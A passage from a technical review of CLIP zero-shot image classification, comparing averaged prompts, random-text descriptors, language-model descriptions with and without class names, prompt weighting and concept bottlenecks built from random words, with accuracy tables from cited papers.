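If each class has its own set of added texts, the text parts no longer cancel, and the difference between two class scores gains an extra term, $v \cdot (\bar{b}_c - \bar{b}_{c'})$. In the example, if waffle gets only "jmhj, !J#m" and pancake gets only "foot loud", pancake now wins by 0.267 to 0.248. The text parts alone put waffle 0.020 behind, twice the lead it gets from the class parts.

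This extra term represents the uneven draws that probably made the separate random sets in Roth et al. less accurate than the shared set. This explanation is an inference, because Roth et al. did not measure the text parts.

The variation between seeds is consistent with this explanation. If each class has its own set of descriptors, accuracy should depend more on which descriptors are drawn. Roth and colleagues did find a larger standard deviation across seeds with separate sets on all three models (1.57 points against 1.01 on ViT-B/32). A more direct test would subtract each descriptor's average score over all classes before comparing scores. If the explanation is right, this should remove most of the deficit.

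There is also independent evidence that text parts vary a lot. In *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023) ranked templates by how strongly they matched a dataset's images. Templates with the word "person", such as "a example of a person practicing {}", came near the top for ImageNet and for SUN397, a dataset of places, although the word has little to do with the classes. They attribute this to such words being common in CLIP's training captions and to many test images happening to include people.

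### The mean and the maximum

An alternative to averaging is to score each class by its best-matching descriptor. Roth and colleagues tried this with DCLIP's real descriptors on ViT-B/32. Average accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.05% with averaging to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP's 55.01%. Accuracy fell on every dataset except Oxford Pets, where it rose from 86.54% to 88.03%. EuroSAT accounts for 43% of the total loss. Without EuroSAT, using the best-matching descriptor scores 0.8 points below averaging and about the same as plain CLIP.

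They argue that if the descriptors' meaning were useful, choosing the most suitable descriptor by taking the maximum score should have helped. But taking the maximum would probably do badly even with useful descriptors. DCLIP's descriptors differ between classes, so the text parts don't cancel, and the maximum selects the descriptor with the largest sum of useful match, text part and interaction. For a wrong class, this is often the descriptor whose error raises the class's score most. The result supports the averaging explanation, but it isn't good evidence that the descriptors' meaning is useless.

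Roth and colleagues also suggest that CLIP's tendency to treat a text as a bag of words may have contributed. Such a model can detect "red", "cube" and "sphere" but cannot reliably tell which object is red. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) traces the problem to the comparison between images and texts. Both the image and text vectors contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, and a linear transformation of the text vectors makes much of it usable. A descriptor's vector could therefore contain its meaning without improving the score.

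Taking the maximum, which assigns an image to the class of its single nearest prompt, is also less accurate than averaging when all classes share the same templates. Volkov and colleagues found this when they classified ImageNet images using SigLIP 2 and seven hand-written templates.

### Hand-written templates and the number of prompts

Nonsense prompts raised average accuracy more than sensible hand-written templates, which should work at least as well if averaging is what matters. Roth and colleagues drew 30 templates at random from a list of 80, which included "A tattoo of a {class}." and "A {class} in a video game." Over the eleven datasets, average accuracy was 55.01% for plain CLIP, 55.58% for the template ensemble and 56.31% for WaffleCLIP's 30 random texts. Random text scored higher than the templates on nine datasets (reported as eight in the paper's text).

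Two datasets, Flowers102 and Oxford Pets, account for two thirds of WaffleCLIP's lead. On Oxford Pets, the hand-written templates scored 83.26%, below plain CLIP's 85.06%. Adding the category word "breed" raised their score to 87.42%, close to the 87.52% WaffleCLIP scored with the same word. Hand-written templates may therefore be a problem mainly when a class name is ambiguous. For instance, "a boxer in a video game" probably suggests the athlete more strongly than the dog. Random strings are less likely to shift all the prompts towards the same wrong meaning.

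Allingham and colleagues found larger losses in accuracy with a bigger and more varied collection of templates. They pooled 247 templates written for many datasets, including ones of satellite images and textures, and applied all of them to every dataset with CLIP ViT-B/16. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Prompts | ImageNet | Flowers102 | Oxford Pets | Average of 11 smaller datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
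| "A photo of {}." | 66.37 | 66.84 | 87.74 | 68.13 |
| Templates written for the dataset, equal average | 68.31 | 71.23 | 88.91 | 70.67 |
| All 247 templates, equal average | 67.59 | 63.62 | 80.87 | 68.98 |
| All 247 templates, weighted | 68.56 | 67.64 | 86.81 | 70.71 |

On Oxford Pets, averaging over all 247 templates gave accuracy 6.87 points lower than using a single prompt. Adding more prompts brings the average closer to the centre of the pool, but that centre depends on which texts the pool contains. If many templates shift a class in the same wrong direction, averaging preserves the shift.

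The number of random texts matters much less than the choice of pool. Four pairs give most of the gain, and Roth and colleagues found that halving or doubling the default of 15 pairs made little difference. This fits the $1/R$ rule, since eight independent prompts remove seven eighths of a single prompt's interaction variance, while going from 30 prompts to 60 removes only another sixtieth of that variance.

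### Why noise in the text vectors does not help

Adding random noise directly to the text vectors did not raise accuracy the way random text did. Roth and colleagues tested this by drawing 30 noisy copies of each class's plain text vector and averaging over them. They used the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for vectors of length 1, which spreads the copies symmetrically around the original. With very little noise, accuracy matched plain CLIP. More noise only lowered it, with a steep drop once the concentration parameter fell to about 10,000. In 512 dimensions, that corresponds to an angle of roughly 13 degrees between a noisy copy and the original.

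Because the noise is symmetric, the noisy copies average back to the direction of the original vector. That vector already contains the interaction of the plain prompt, and averaging them does not remove the interaction. In the example, noisy copies of the plain vectors would average about 0.28 for waffle and 0.29 for pancake, up to a common scaling factor, so the prediction would still be pancake. With finitely many copies, some noise also remains, which can only hurt accuracy on average.

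Added text can move the centre. Each new text replaces the plain prompt's interaction with a different one, and the average over many texts approaches $m + a_c$ plus a text part that all classes share. The benefit comes from the distance between this centre and the plain prompt's vector, which must differ between classes because a shift shared by all of them would cancel.

*DEFTS* (2026) compared hand-written templates: the bare class name, "a photo of a {class}" and more carefully written ones. Better templates steadily raised CLIP's accuracy. The template made much less difference when the classifier used the text vectors only to define a subspace and placed each class at the mean of its images within that subspace. The wording seems to affect mainly where each class vector points, and much less which image information the text vectors can pick up as a group.

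### Weighting the prompts

Equal averaging gives every template the same weight, however useful it is. Allingham and colleagues instead weighted the 247 templates automatically, without labelled images. Their method measures how strongly a template's best class matches the images, then subtracts the scores the template gets on images in general. This correction reduces the advantage of words like "person". The weighted average recovered most of the accuracy lost to the irrelevant templates, and over the eleven smaller datasets it matched the accuracy of the templates written for each dataset. All classes share the same weights, so the text parts still cancel.

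*CARPRT* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives each class its own template weights, arguing that "an aerial view of" suits "airport" but not "apple". For each class and template, it averages the scores of the images that the template assigns to the class, then gives higher weights to templates with higher averages. Over eleven datasets with ViT-B/16 and the same 247 templates, accuracy was 64.26% with equal weights, 65.13% with weights shared across classes and 67.45% with class-specific weights. Averaging CARPRT's weights across classes lowered accuracy by 2.39 points.

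They also offer a probabilistic theory of prompt ensembling, which treats similarity as a measure of how likely an image is, given a class. Under this theory, sharing weights across classes assumes that the right weighting does not depend on the class. Class-specific weights can represent everything that shared weights can, and more. This is an argument for class-specific weights, but it does not explain why nonsense prompts would help.

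CARPRT's gain suggests that, for meaningful templates, part of the interaction is useful information that equal averaging discards. However, class-specific weights also change each class's overall score level, and CARPRT sets them using the unlabelled test images, so some of the gain may come from correcting for classes that CLIP predicts too often or too rarely.

Volkov and colleagues give a rough upper limit for this kind of gain. Choosing the best of seven templates for each ImageNet class raised SigLIP 2's accuracy to 89.96%, almost five points above the average of all seven. But they chose the templates using the labels of the test images, so some of the improvement is luck.

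Weighting prompts also helps outside image classification. *Leveraging Prediction Entropy for Automatic Prompt Weighting in Zero-Shot Audio-Language Classification* (2026) studies models that match sounds with texts. It bases prompt weights on how uncertain the predictions are, and reports an average gain of 0.9 points over its baselines.

### What averaging does not explain

The derivation may partly explain why DCLIP changed more of plain CLIP's predictions than random text did. DCLIP gives each class different descriptors, so the descriptors' contributions don't cancel between classes, and this would change predictions even if the descriptors were meaningless. The right control would give each class its own set of random text, but the published comparison includes only DCLIP and WaffleCLIP.

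The accuracy of mixed prompts is better evidence that averaging doesn't explain the whole effect. On all three CLIP models, combining random text with GPT-3's descriptors was more accurate than using either alone. If the descriptors added only parts of the text that averaging doesn't cancel, mixing them in should have lowered WaffleCLIP's accuracy. They must contribute something else, though it may only be a hint of the general category, as on Oxford Pets.

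*Learning to Prompt with Text Only Supervision for Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that CuPL, which uses full-sentence descriptions, was more accurate than WaffleCLIP with category words when CuPL's descriptions were written for the classes being tested. On new datasets, where CuPL had no such descriptions, WaffleCLIP was more accurate.

Random text also can't correct an error that stays the same whatever text is added, because that error belongs to the class part. The Waterbirds dataset tests for one such error, relying on the background to tell land birds from water birds. *DoubleCCA* (2024) found that random words and characters pulled the vectors of different classes closer together and did not make the classifier more robust to the background. Trager and colleagues averaged over prompts that mention land and water backgrounds, so the added text varied the source of the error, and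 accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 45.3% to 64.6%.

It is unclear why the centre of many nonsense prompts should be a better class vector than "A photo of a waffle.", a phrase much closer to CLIP's training captions. The derivation shows how averaging removes the plain prompt's interaction, but not why that interaction lowers accuracy overall. No one appears to have measured the class parts, text parts and interactions for random strings, although this would require only a text encoder, a list of class names and a set of labelled images.

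## What descriptions contribute when the class name is removed

Every DCLIP prompt contains the class name, so DCLIP's accuracy reflects both the information in the descriptors and the benefit of averaging over many prompts that repeat the name. A test without class names removes the averaging benefit by scoring the descriptors alone. For example, "Waffle, which has a grid pattern" becomes "a grid pattern", and the classifier can recognise a waffle only if CLIP matches the image to that description.

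If $\bar{t}_c$ is the average text vector of the descriptors for class $c$, the difference between two class scores is now

$$s_c - s_{c'} = v \cdot (\bar{t}_c - \bar{t}_{c'})$$

Without class names, WaffleCLIP's shared random text would give every class the same $\bar{t}_c$, so each image would score equally for all classes and the classifier could only guess. If a language model's descriptors do better than guessing, they must contain some information about their classes.

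Low accuracy without the class name is harder to interpret. A phrase that matches most photographs raises the score of its own class on every image, as it does with the separate random sets. Some descriptors also make sense only with the name, which is why Menon and Vondrick kept it in the prompt. A descriptor that fails alone could therefore still be useful beside the name.

### Early evidence from attributes and adjectives

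In *VL-Taboo*, Vogel, Shvetsova and colleagues (2022) removed class names from prompts for CUB and AWA2, a dataset of 50 animal classes. They tested CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and FLAVA (another model that matches images with text). The prompts began with "a photo of a bird" or "a photo of an animal" and listed attributes from the datasets' annotations, so a language model's mistakes could not affect the result.

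All three models were much less accurate without the names. Accuracy rose as the prompts listed more attributes, which shows that the models got some information from them. But the test favoured the correct class. On CUB, the prompt for the correct species listed attributes that annotators had seen in the photograph being classified, while the prompts for other species listed attributes typical of those species.

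Vogel and colleagues also tested names against attributes by comparing two prompts for each image, one with the correct name and only wrong attributes, and the other with a wrong name and only correct attributes. All three models favored the prompt with the correct name, CLIP and OpenCLIP more strongly than FLAVA.

A likely reason is that CLIP learned many of the names directly from captions. CLIP's training data is not public, so the researchers counted class names in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image–text pairs. Most ImageNet names appeared between 100 and 100,000 times. "Black and gold garden spider" appeared only 82 times, yet OpenCLIP recognised 90% of the images of it. That name is itself a description, so removing a name can also remove visual information.

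In *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models for Object Recognition*, Buettner and Kovashka (2023) tested CLIP with GPT-3's descriptions of the ImageNetV2 classes. Replacing the class names with "an object" lowered accuracy by up to 40.5 percentage points. Replacing the adjectives with random ones lowered it by 4.1 points when each class had a one-sentence description, and by less with DCLIP's lists of descriptors.

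These two changes differ in more than size, because the prompts with random adjectives still contained the class name and nouns such as "bill" and "wings". The random-adjective experiment therefore shows that the right adjective adds little when the prompt includes the class name, but it doesn't measure what adjectives contribute without it.

### Descriptors without names

Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, repeated the test on ImageNet with Menon and Vondrick's published descriptors. With CLIP's ResNet50 model, accuracy was 59.47% with class names and 15.50% without them. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the descriptors contain information about the classes, but far too little to account for DCLIP's accuracy.

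In *Real Classification by Description*, Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024) tested six datasets with more specific classes. They replaced each class name with a general category, such as "bird" for "rhinoceros auklet", and compared DCLIP's short descriptors with longer, free-form sentences. The figures are percent accuracies for ViT-B/32.

| Dataset | Name only | Name and short descriptors | Short descriptors, no name | Sentences, no name |
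|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs120 (breeds) | 54.0 | 55.8 | 2.7 | 16.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 81.6 | 87.3 | 16.0 | 42.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 54.2 | 55.4 | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| CUB | 51.5 | 51.5 | 3.7 | 15.1 |
| Flowers102 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 6.2 | 21.4 |
| Food101 | 62.1 | 67.5 | 25.6 | 55.7 |

Without the class name, short descriptors do poorly on all six datasets, reaching only 3.7% accuracy on birds. This fits the earlier finding that swapping GPT-3's descriptions between bird species doesn't reduce accuracy.

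Full sentences do better everywhere, and on Food101 they come within 7 points of the names. Baron and colleagues removed the names with a language model and then searched for remaining variants, but this can't remove every clue to the class. A sentence that lists a dish's ingredients, for example, nearly names it. Some of the advantage may come from such clues and some from the fuller description, and the accuracies alone don't show how much each contributes.

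A larger model doesn't necessarily help. On CUB, switching to ViT-L/14 raised accuracy with names only from 51.5% to 62.6%, but accuracy with short descriptors was 3.6%, no better than with the smaller model. On Food101, however, accuracy with short descriptors rose from 25.6% to 40.4%.

### The effect of the baseline prompt

Gare and colleagues reported 59.47% accuracy with class names and descriptors, 4.16 points higher than the 55.31% they got with the bare class name as the prompt. Roth and colleagues reported 58.16% for the same model with the prompt "A photo of a {class}.", which would reduce the gain to 1.31 points. About two thirds of the descriptors' apparent benefit therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

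Comparing figures from two papers is risky, because details such as the spelling of the class names can also affect accuracy. However, Gare and colleagues ran both baselines themselves on four other test sets, again with ResNet50:

| Test set | Bare name | "A photo of a {class}." | Name and GPT-3 descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 49.39 | 51.34 | 52.84 |
| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 31.58 | 33.30 | 33.75 |
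| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 20.92 | 21.61 | 23.51 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 58.10 | 56.20 | 57.32 |

On ImageNetV2, the gain from descriptors falls from 3.45 points to 1.50 with the better baseline, and on sketches it falls from 2.17 to 0.45. On ImageNet-R, accuracy with descriptors is 1.12 points higher than with "A photo of a" but 0.78 points lower than with the bare name. The "A photo of a" prompt lowers accuracy on this dataset, presumably because the images are mostly not photographs.

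Words that describe the style of the images can help more than descriptions of the classes. Gare and colleagues looked for attributes that matched a test set better than they matched ImageNet, without using labels. For ImageNet-R, these included "cartoon" and "painting". They put the top five into prompts such as "A cartoon photo of a {class}" and averaged the results. Accuracy was 59.29% on ImageNet-R and 35.31% on sketches, both higher than with GPT-3's descriptors. GPT-3's descriptors were slightly better on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. Five unrelated words would be a useful control, since averaging five prompts could help by itself.

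### Choosing attributes with labelled images

The drop to 15.50% without names could mean that GPT-3's descriptors contain little that CLIP can use to tell the classes apart. Or the descriptors could be useful but attached to the wrong classes, because GPT-3 wrote them without seeing any images.

Gare and colleagues favour the second explanation. They give the example of strawberries, which GPT-3 describes as red, although every strawberry in ImageNet-S is a colourless drawing. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-S, however, accuracy falls by 43% of its original value with bare names and by 38% with descriptors alone, so the overall accuracies don't show that this kind of mismatch affects descriptors more than names.

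In their main experiment, they used labelled images to choose the phrases for each class. They computed the similarity between ImageNet training images and every phrase in a pool, then trained a linear classifier on those similarities. For each class, they kept the five phrases with the largest weights. At test time, they weighted these five phrases equally and left class names out of the prompts.

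Reselecting attributes from GPT-3's own descriptors raised accuracy from 15.50% to 19.40%. Selecting them from VAW and LSA, two large datasets of visual attributes, raised it to 23.80%. Gare and colleagues conclude that the attributes are informative because of the selection, not the vocabulary. Their results only partly support this, because reselection added 3.90 points and the new vocabulary added another 4.40. The first gain also includes the benefit of labelled images, which GPT-3 did not have.

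With the class names back in the prompts, five selected attributes per class gave 59.53% accuracy, compared with 59.47% for GPT-3's descriptors. The selected attributes are clearly better without the names, but adding the names almost eliminates the difference. Accuracy with names is therefore a poor measure of descriptor quality, and Gare and colleagues recommend that anyone who presents descriptors as explanations also report accuracy without names.

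The highest class-name-free result in their paper, 45.53%, is weaker evidence than it appears. It uses the full VAW and LSA pool and multiplies each phrase's similarity by a weight learned from 16 labelled images per class. This is a trained linear classifier, so the right comparison is a linear probe trained on the same number of images:

| Labelled images per class | Weighted attributes | Linear probe |
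|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.17 | 24.46 |
| 2 | 30.64 | 35.09 |
| 4 | 37.20 | 44.60 |
| 8 | 42.60 | 52.31 |
| 16 | 45.53 | 57.10 |

The linear probe is more accurate in every row, so most of the increase from 15.50% to 45.53% could come from the labels, with the attributes serving mainly as measurements to train on. Random strings can also provide such measurements. Gare and colleagues trained a classifier on all of ImageNet using only the images' similarities to random strings, and it reached 65.37% accuracy, compared with 71.05% for real attributes and GPT-3 descriptors combined.

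Given that result, the 18.06% they report for the full pool of GPT-3 descriptors, weighted with 16 images per class, is surprisingly low. The random strings had far more training images, but the extra images improve a linear probe on the image vectors by only 16 points. The low figure probably comes more from how the method selects and weights the phrases than from a lack of information in them.

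Selected attributes can be useful where CLIP hasn't learned the class names. On iNaturalist, a dataset whose classes have scientific names, CLIP was 3% accurate with the names. Using a few labelled images per class to select from about 600 general attributes raised accuracy to 7.25%, although many of those attributes were meant for describing people.

### Keeping one prompt with the name

Ma and colleagues designed a test that keeps the class name but prevents averaging over it. Each class has exactly one prompt with its name, such as "An image of apple pie.", and a few descriptions without it, such as "crispy brown crust". Apart from an overall scaling factor, the score is

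$$s(c, x) = w \, \phi(n_c, x) + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \phi(d_{c,j}, x)$$

where $n_c$ is the prompt with the name, $d_{c,1}, \ldots, d_{c,m}$ are the $m$ descriptions, and $w$ is the weight on the name. With $w = 0$, only the descriptions count. With a very large $w$, the classifier behaves like plain CLIP.

Their method chooses the descriptions separately for each test image:

1. CLIP compares the image with the class names alone and keeps the best few candidates, usually three.
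2. For every class and every description in a pool, the method looks up the average similarity between the description and labelled training images of that class.
3. For each candidate, it looks for descriptions that match the candidate's training images better than those of its rivals, and keeps those with the largest average difference, five in the main test.
4. The candidate with the highest score wins.

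If the candidates are an albatross and a penguin, for example, "is a seabird" fits both equally well and is not used, while "sailing through the air" favours the albatross. The albatross could get different descriptions if it were compared with other candidates.

The next table shows accuracy with ViT-B/32. The last two columns use the same selection method, first on a pool of random text and then on DCLIP's descriptors.

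| Dataset | CLIP | Language model's own assignment | Random text, selected | Real descriptors, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.87 | 61.99 | 62.18 | 62.57 |
| ImageNetV2 | 54.74 | 55.09 | 55.22 | 55.48 |
| CUB | 51.69 | 51.79 | 52.31 | 53.80 |
| EuroSAT | 40.92 | 43.31 | 40.82 | 49.89 |
| Places365 | 39.01 | 39.91 | 40.44 | 42.64 |
| DTD | 43.09 | 43.09 | 44.73 | 47.23 |
| Flowers102 | 62.81 | 62.97 | 66.12 | 66.37 |

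For every column except plain CLIP, Ma and colleagues report the best result over all values of $w$. This slightly inflates the results for all three kinds of text. It also limits the harm from bad descriptions, because a large $w$ overrides them. The language model's own assignment is hardly better than plain CLIP on most datasets, so little of DCLIP's gain remains without averaging over the name.

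Real descriptors selected with labelled images beat plain CLIP on all seven datasets, and Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen descriptions help. Their random-text control limits that conclusion, because selected random text beats the language model's assignment on six of the seven datasets. On Flowers102, it provides 3.31 of the 3.56 points that selected real descriptors gain over CLIP. Without EuroSAT, where results are unstable, random text accounts for slightly more than half of the average gain.

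Random text can help because the method uses labels to select descriptions, and some meaningless strings happen to match one candidate's training images better than another's. Real descriptors still do better than random text on every dataset, by 1.5 to 2.5 points on CUB, Places365 and DTD. That difference is the best evidence in the experiment that the meaning of the descriptions contributes something.

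### Selected descriptions with the name in every prompt

Ma and colleagues also ran their method with the class name in every prompt, as is usual. For comparison, they list WaffleCLIP and FuDD, which has a language model describe the differences between easily confused classes. The column with 50 descriptions uses a pool that a language model wrote for a similar purpose.

| Dataset | CLIP | WaffleCLIP | FuDD | 5 selected descriptions | 50 selected descriptions |
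|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.87 | 63.31 | 64.19 | 61.59 | 63.51 |
| ImageNetV2 | 54.74 | 55.92 | 56.75 | 53.61 | 55.41 |
| CUB | 51.69 | 52.38 | 54.30 | 55.89 | 56.45 |
| EuroSAT | 40.92 | 44.31 | 45.18 | 50.05 | 44.46 |
| Places365 | 39.01 | 40.56 | 42.17 | 42.77 | 43.62 |
| DTD | 43.09 | 43.16 | 44.84 | 48.83 | 47.66 |
| Flowers102 | 62.81 | 66.27 | 67.62 | 66.99 | 69.51 |

Five selected descriptions beat WaffleCLIP's 30 random texts on five datasets and FuDD's much larger sets on four. On ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the selected descriptions do worse than plain CLIP. Ma and colleagues suggest that objects in the background of the training images distort the selection of descriptions for these two datasets.

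WaffleCLIP and FuDD use no labelled images, whereas Ma and colleagues' selection used 29 per class on CUB and 732 on ImageNet. Its lead over FuDD on CUB depends on having enough labels. With five labelled images per class, its accuracy was 54.00%, slightly below FuDD's 54.30%.

Averaging probably isn't the main source of the improvement. Scoring each candidate by its best-matching description instead of the mean lowered accuracy only slightly on CUB (from 55.89% to 55.63%) and DTD (from 48.83% to 48.09%), and raised it on Flowers102 (from 66.99% to 68.29%).

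### The effect of the shortlist

Ma and colleagues test descriptions without the class name by setting the name's weight to zero. On ImageNet, selected descriptions reach about 50% accuracy, the language model's own assignment 11.65%, and randomly assigned descriptions 0.08%. These figures are almost certainly not comparable, because the selected descriptions are used only to choose among three candidates that CLIP has already found using the class names.

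The other two results appear to come from a choice among all 1,000 classes. Plain CLIP's first choice is correct for 61.87% of the images, so the correct class is in the three-class shortlist at least that often. Picking one of the three at random would give at least 20.6% accuracy, and both results are well below that. The 0.08% for random assignment is also close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

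The class names thus still strongly influence the predictions, even with a weight of zero. Within the shortlist, the descriptions are also less accurate than the names. CLIP's first choice by name is correct for 61.87% of ImageNet images, and using the selected descriptions to choose among the same three candidates lowers accuracy by about 12 points. On CUB, accuracy drops from 51.69% to 41.53%. A fair comparison would score all three kinds of assignment within the same shortlist.

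Ma and colleagues checked whether the shortlist alone helps the language model's assignment and found almost no change on any dataset. But they used the best value of $w$ for each dataset, where the class name can still dominate, so the result may not hold at $w = 0$.

The language model's assignment and the random assignment are comparable because both seem to cover all classes. On ImageNet, accuracy is 11.65% with the language model's assignment and 0.08% with the random one, so the language model attached informative descriptions to many classes. The gaps are smaller on CUB (3.47% against 0.43%) and Flowers102 (3.19% against 1.01%). The descriptions seem to be good enough to distinguish very different classes, such as dogs and teapots, but not similar ones, such as two species of warbler.

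### Whether CLIP can see what the descriptors describe

A descriptor can be accurate and still be useless to CLIP. Baron and colleagues tested this on individual parts of the birds in CUB. GPT-4 wrote an attribute for a species, such as "A bird with red wings", and five false alternatives, which might differ only in colour. CLIP chose among the six, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.17.

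| Kind of attribute | CLIP | CLIP after fine-tuning | GPT-4-vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Shape | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Size | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

CLIP's average over the three kinds was 0.33. It scored highest on neck size (0.59) and body colour (0.50). On beak shape it scored 0.15, slightly worse than guessing. Descriptions of bird species usually consist of the shapes and colours of small parts, which helps explain why these descriptions contribute so little.

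The test may somewhat understate CLIP's ability. GPT-4 wrote the answer key for each species as a whole, so the key can be wrong for a young bird or for a photograph that hides the relevant part. GPT-4-vision scored much higher against the same key, but it could have recognised the species and recalled its features without seeing them.

This evidence makes it harder to say whether the descriptors are uninformative or badly chosen. GPT-3's descriptors are informative enough to beat guessing by a wide margin on ImageNet, and selecting them better improves the results. But selecting descriptions by how well they separate classes in CLIP can favor phrases that don't describe those classes accurately. In Ma and colleagues' published examples from DTD, the descriptions selected for "blotchy" include "Uniform pattern of parallel ridges", and those for "crosshatched" include "often surrounded by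 loose debris".

The other option is to improve the model. Baron and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on images paired with descriptions that didn't contain class names, using classes that were not in the test sets. As the table shows, the average score rose for all three kinds of attribute but stayed well below GPT-4-vision's. Scores for individual attributes changed unevenly, with wing shape rising from 0.10 to 0.62 and belly colour falling from 0.35 to 0.20.

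## Random words in trained concept bottlenecks

The texts in a concept bottleneck don't contain the class name, so the bottleneck can't gain accuracy by averaging over prompts that repeat the name. Even so, Yan and colleagues found that a large enough set of random words could replace a language model's concepts with little loss of accuracy on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species.

### Random words on bird photographs

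Their bottleneck is the simple kind, a trained linear layer on CLIP scores from ViT-B/32. They compared three kinds of concept:

| Kind | How they made it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 concepts | Asked GPT-3 for the useful visual features of each class | "sloping forehead", "distinctive white throat" |
| Random words | Drew one to five words from the whole English vocabulary | "boy champagne", "allied whose acrobat" |
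| Near-synonyms | Put one to three random colours before "wings" | "orange wings", "lime,navy wings" |

With 512 concepts, equal to the embedding dimension of ViT-B/32, random words did about as well as GPT-3's concepts. Their accuracy fell only slightly with 256 concepts but dropped sharply with 64.

Yan and colleagues show this pattern in a graph and give exact accuracies for 4 and 512 concepts on eight datasets. ImageNet Animals is the ImageNet subset covering 397 kinds of animal.

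| Dataset | Random words, 4 | GPT-3, 4 | Random words, 512 | GPT-3, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2.42 | 12.98 | 64.79 | 67.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.26 | 60.30 | 92.81 | 93.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.17 | 16.13 | 77.40 | 77.55 |
| Flowers102 | 3.33 | 28.92 | 90.20* | 90.78* |
| Food101 | 7.79 | 16.23 | 82.65* | 82.50* |
| Oxford Pets | 14.31 | 28.07 | 83.61* | 86.01* |
| Stanford Cars | 5.06 | 13.41 | 75.09 | 75.13 |
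| ImageNet Animals | 3.78 | 8.81 | 75.12 | 75.75 |

\* As many concepts as GPT-3's whole list for the dataset, instead of 512.

With the long lists, random words average 80.21% accuracy and GPT-3's concepts average 81.13%. CUB and Oxford Pets account for 71% of that gap, and the gap averages 0.35 points on the other six datasets. On CUB, which Yan and colleagues use as their main example, GPT-3's concepts are 2.85 points ahead, so "equal accuracy" is only approximately true there.

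It is hard to say whether a gap of that size is real. The table gives only one figure per setting and doesn't show how much results vary between draws of random words. What appears to be the same setting, 512 GPT-3 concepts on CIFAR-100, scores 77.55% in this table and 75.41% in another table in the paper, so differences of about two points may come from details of the training.

With four concepts, the gap is much larger, averaging 13.3 points. But this comparison probably favours GPT-3's concepts, because Yan and colleagues appear to have picked them from a larger pool with a search that uses labelled images, whereas they generated only as many random phrases as they needed. On CUB, eight GPT-3 concepts chosen by the search reach 31.67%, compared with 7.02% for eight drawn evenly from the same pool. Running the search on a large pool of random phrases would show how much of the gap is due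 to meaning.

### Why near-synonyms behave differently

Near-synonyms do better than random words when there are few concepts but worse when there are many. Both effects occur because the phrases all measure wing colour. Every colour phrase ends in "wings", so their text vectors point in similar directions and their scores largely repeat each other. The five-hundredth phrase therefore adds little to the first few dozen, and wing colour alone can't separate 200 species.

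Suppose birds differ only in wing colour and bill length, which we describe with two invented numbers. Species A is (0.6, 0.2), B has the same wing colour but a longer bill (0.6, 0.5), and C has the same bill length as A but a different wing colour (0.9, 0.2).

| Concept | Text vector | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red wings | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| orange wings | (0.99, 0.14) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
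| boy champagne | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The two colour phrases hardly distinguish A from B, because neither responds much to the bill. "Boy champagne" has nothing to do with bills, but it separates A from B by 0.24 because its vector happens to point in a different direction. Random words are useful in a long list because their vectors point in varied directions, so together they pick up most of the differences between images.

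In a short list, it matters more that each concept measures a way in which birds differ. "Red wings" separates A from C by 0.30 and "boy champagne" by 0.18. Real image vectors have 512 dimensions, and bird species probably differ noticeably along only some of them, so a single random phrase is likely to do much worse than in this example.

Yan and colleagues explain the result for long lists with a conjecture that the vectors of random texts are nearly at right angles to each other, so 512 of them preserve the image vector, whereas near-synonyms lose information. In the example, though, the bill still affects the score for "orange wings", and a final layer could recover that information by subtracting the score for "red wings". But the layer would need weights about six times as large as for "boy champagne", which makes the information hard to learn and easily obscured by noise.

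### What the trained layer contributes

Yan and colleagues also tried GPT-3's concepts without a trained layer, which lets us see how much of the accuracy comes from the labels. The first two columns below involve no training, and the last is for a classifier trained directly on the image vectors.

| Dataset | Class names, untrained | GPT-3 concepts, untrained | GPT-3 concepts, trained | Random words, trained | Image vectors, trained |
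|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 54.49 | 30.07 | 77.55 | 77.40 | 79.30 |
| Stanford Cars | 57.87 | 5.42 | 75.13 | 75.09 | 79.95 |
| Flowers102 | 60.19 | 9.80 | 90.78 | 90.20* | 92.35 |
| ImageNet Animals | 59.44 | 9.13 | 75.75 | 75.12 | 75.31 |

On Stanford Cars, training the weights on labelled photographs raises the accuracy of GPT-3's concepts from 5.42% to 75.13%. Random words do equally well after training, even though some of GPT-3's concepts nearly name the class, such as "Porsche logo on front grille and trunk lid". The trained bottlenecks score within five percentage points of the classifier that uses the image vectors directly, whichever texts they contain.

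The comparison with 512 concepts changes only the texts. The encoders, the images, the number of concepts and the form of the final layer stay the same. Only the final layer's weights connect a phrase such as "boy champagne" to any bird. This layer is very flexible. For CUB it has 512 weights for each of 200 species, or 102,400 in total, as many as a linear probe on the image vectors has.

### Concepts written for other classes

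A language model's concepts don't have to be about the dataset's classes either. Yan and colleagues ran their search on concepts GPT-3 wrote for those classes, concepts it wrote for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a pool they made with ChatGPT.

| Dataset and number of concepts | GPT-3, own classes | GPT-3, ImageNet classes | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 8 | 31.67 | 30.81 | 21.66 |
| CUB, 16 | 48.55 | 49.29 | 40.28 |
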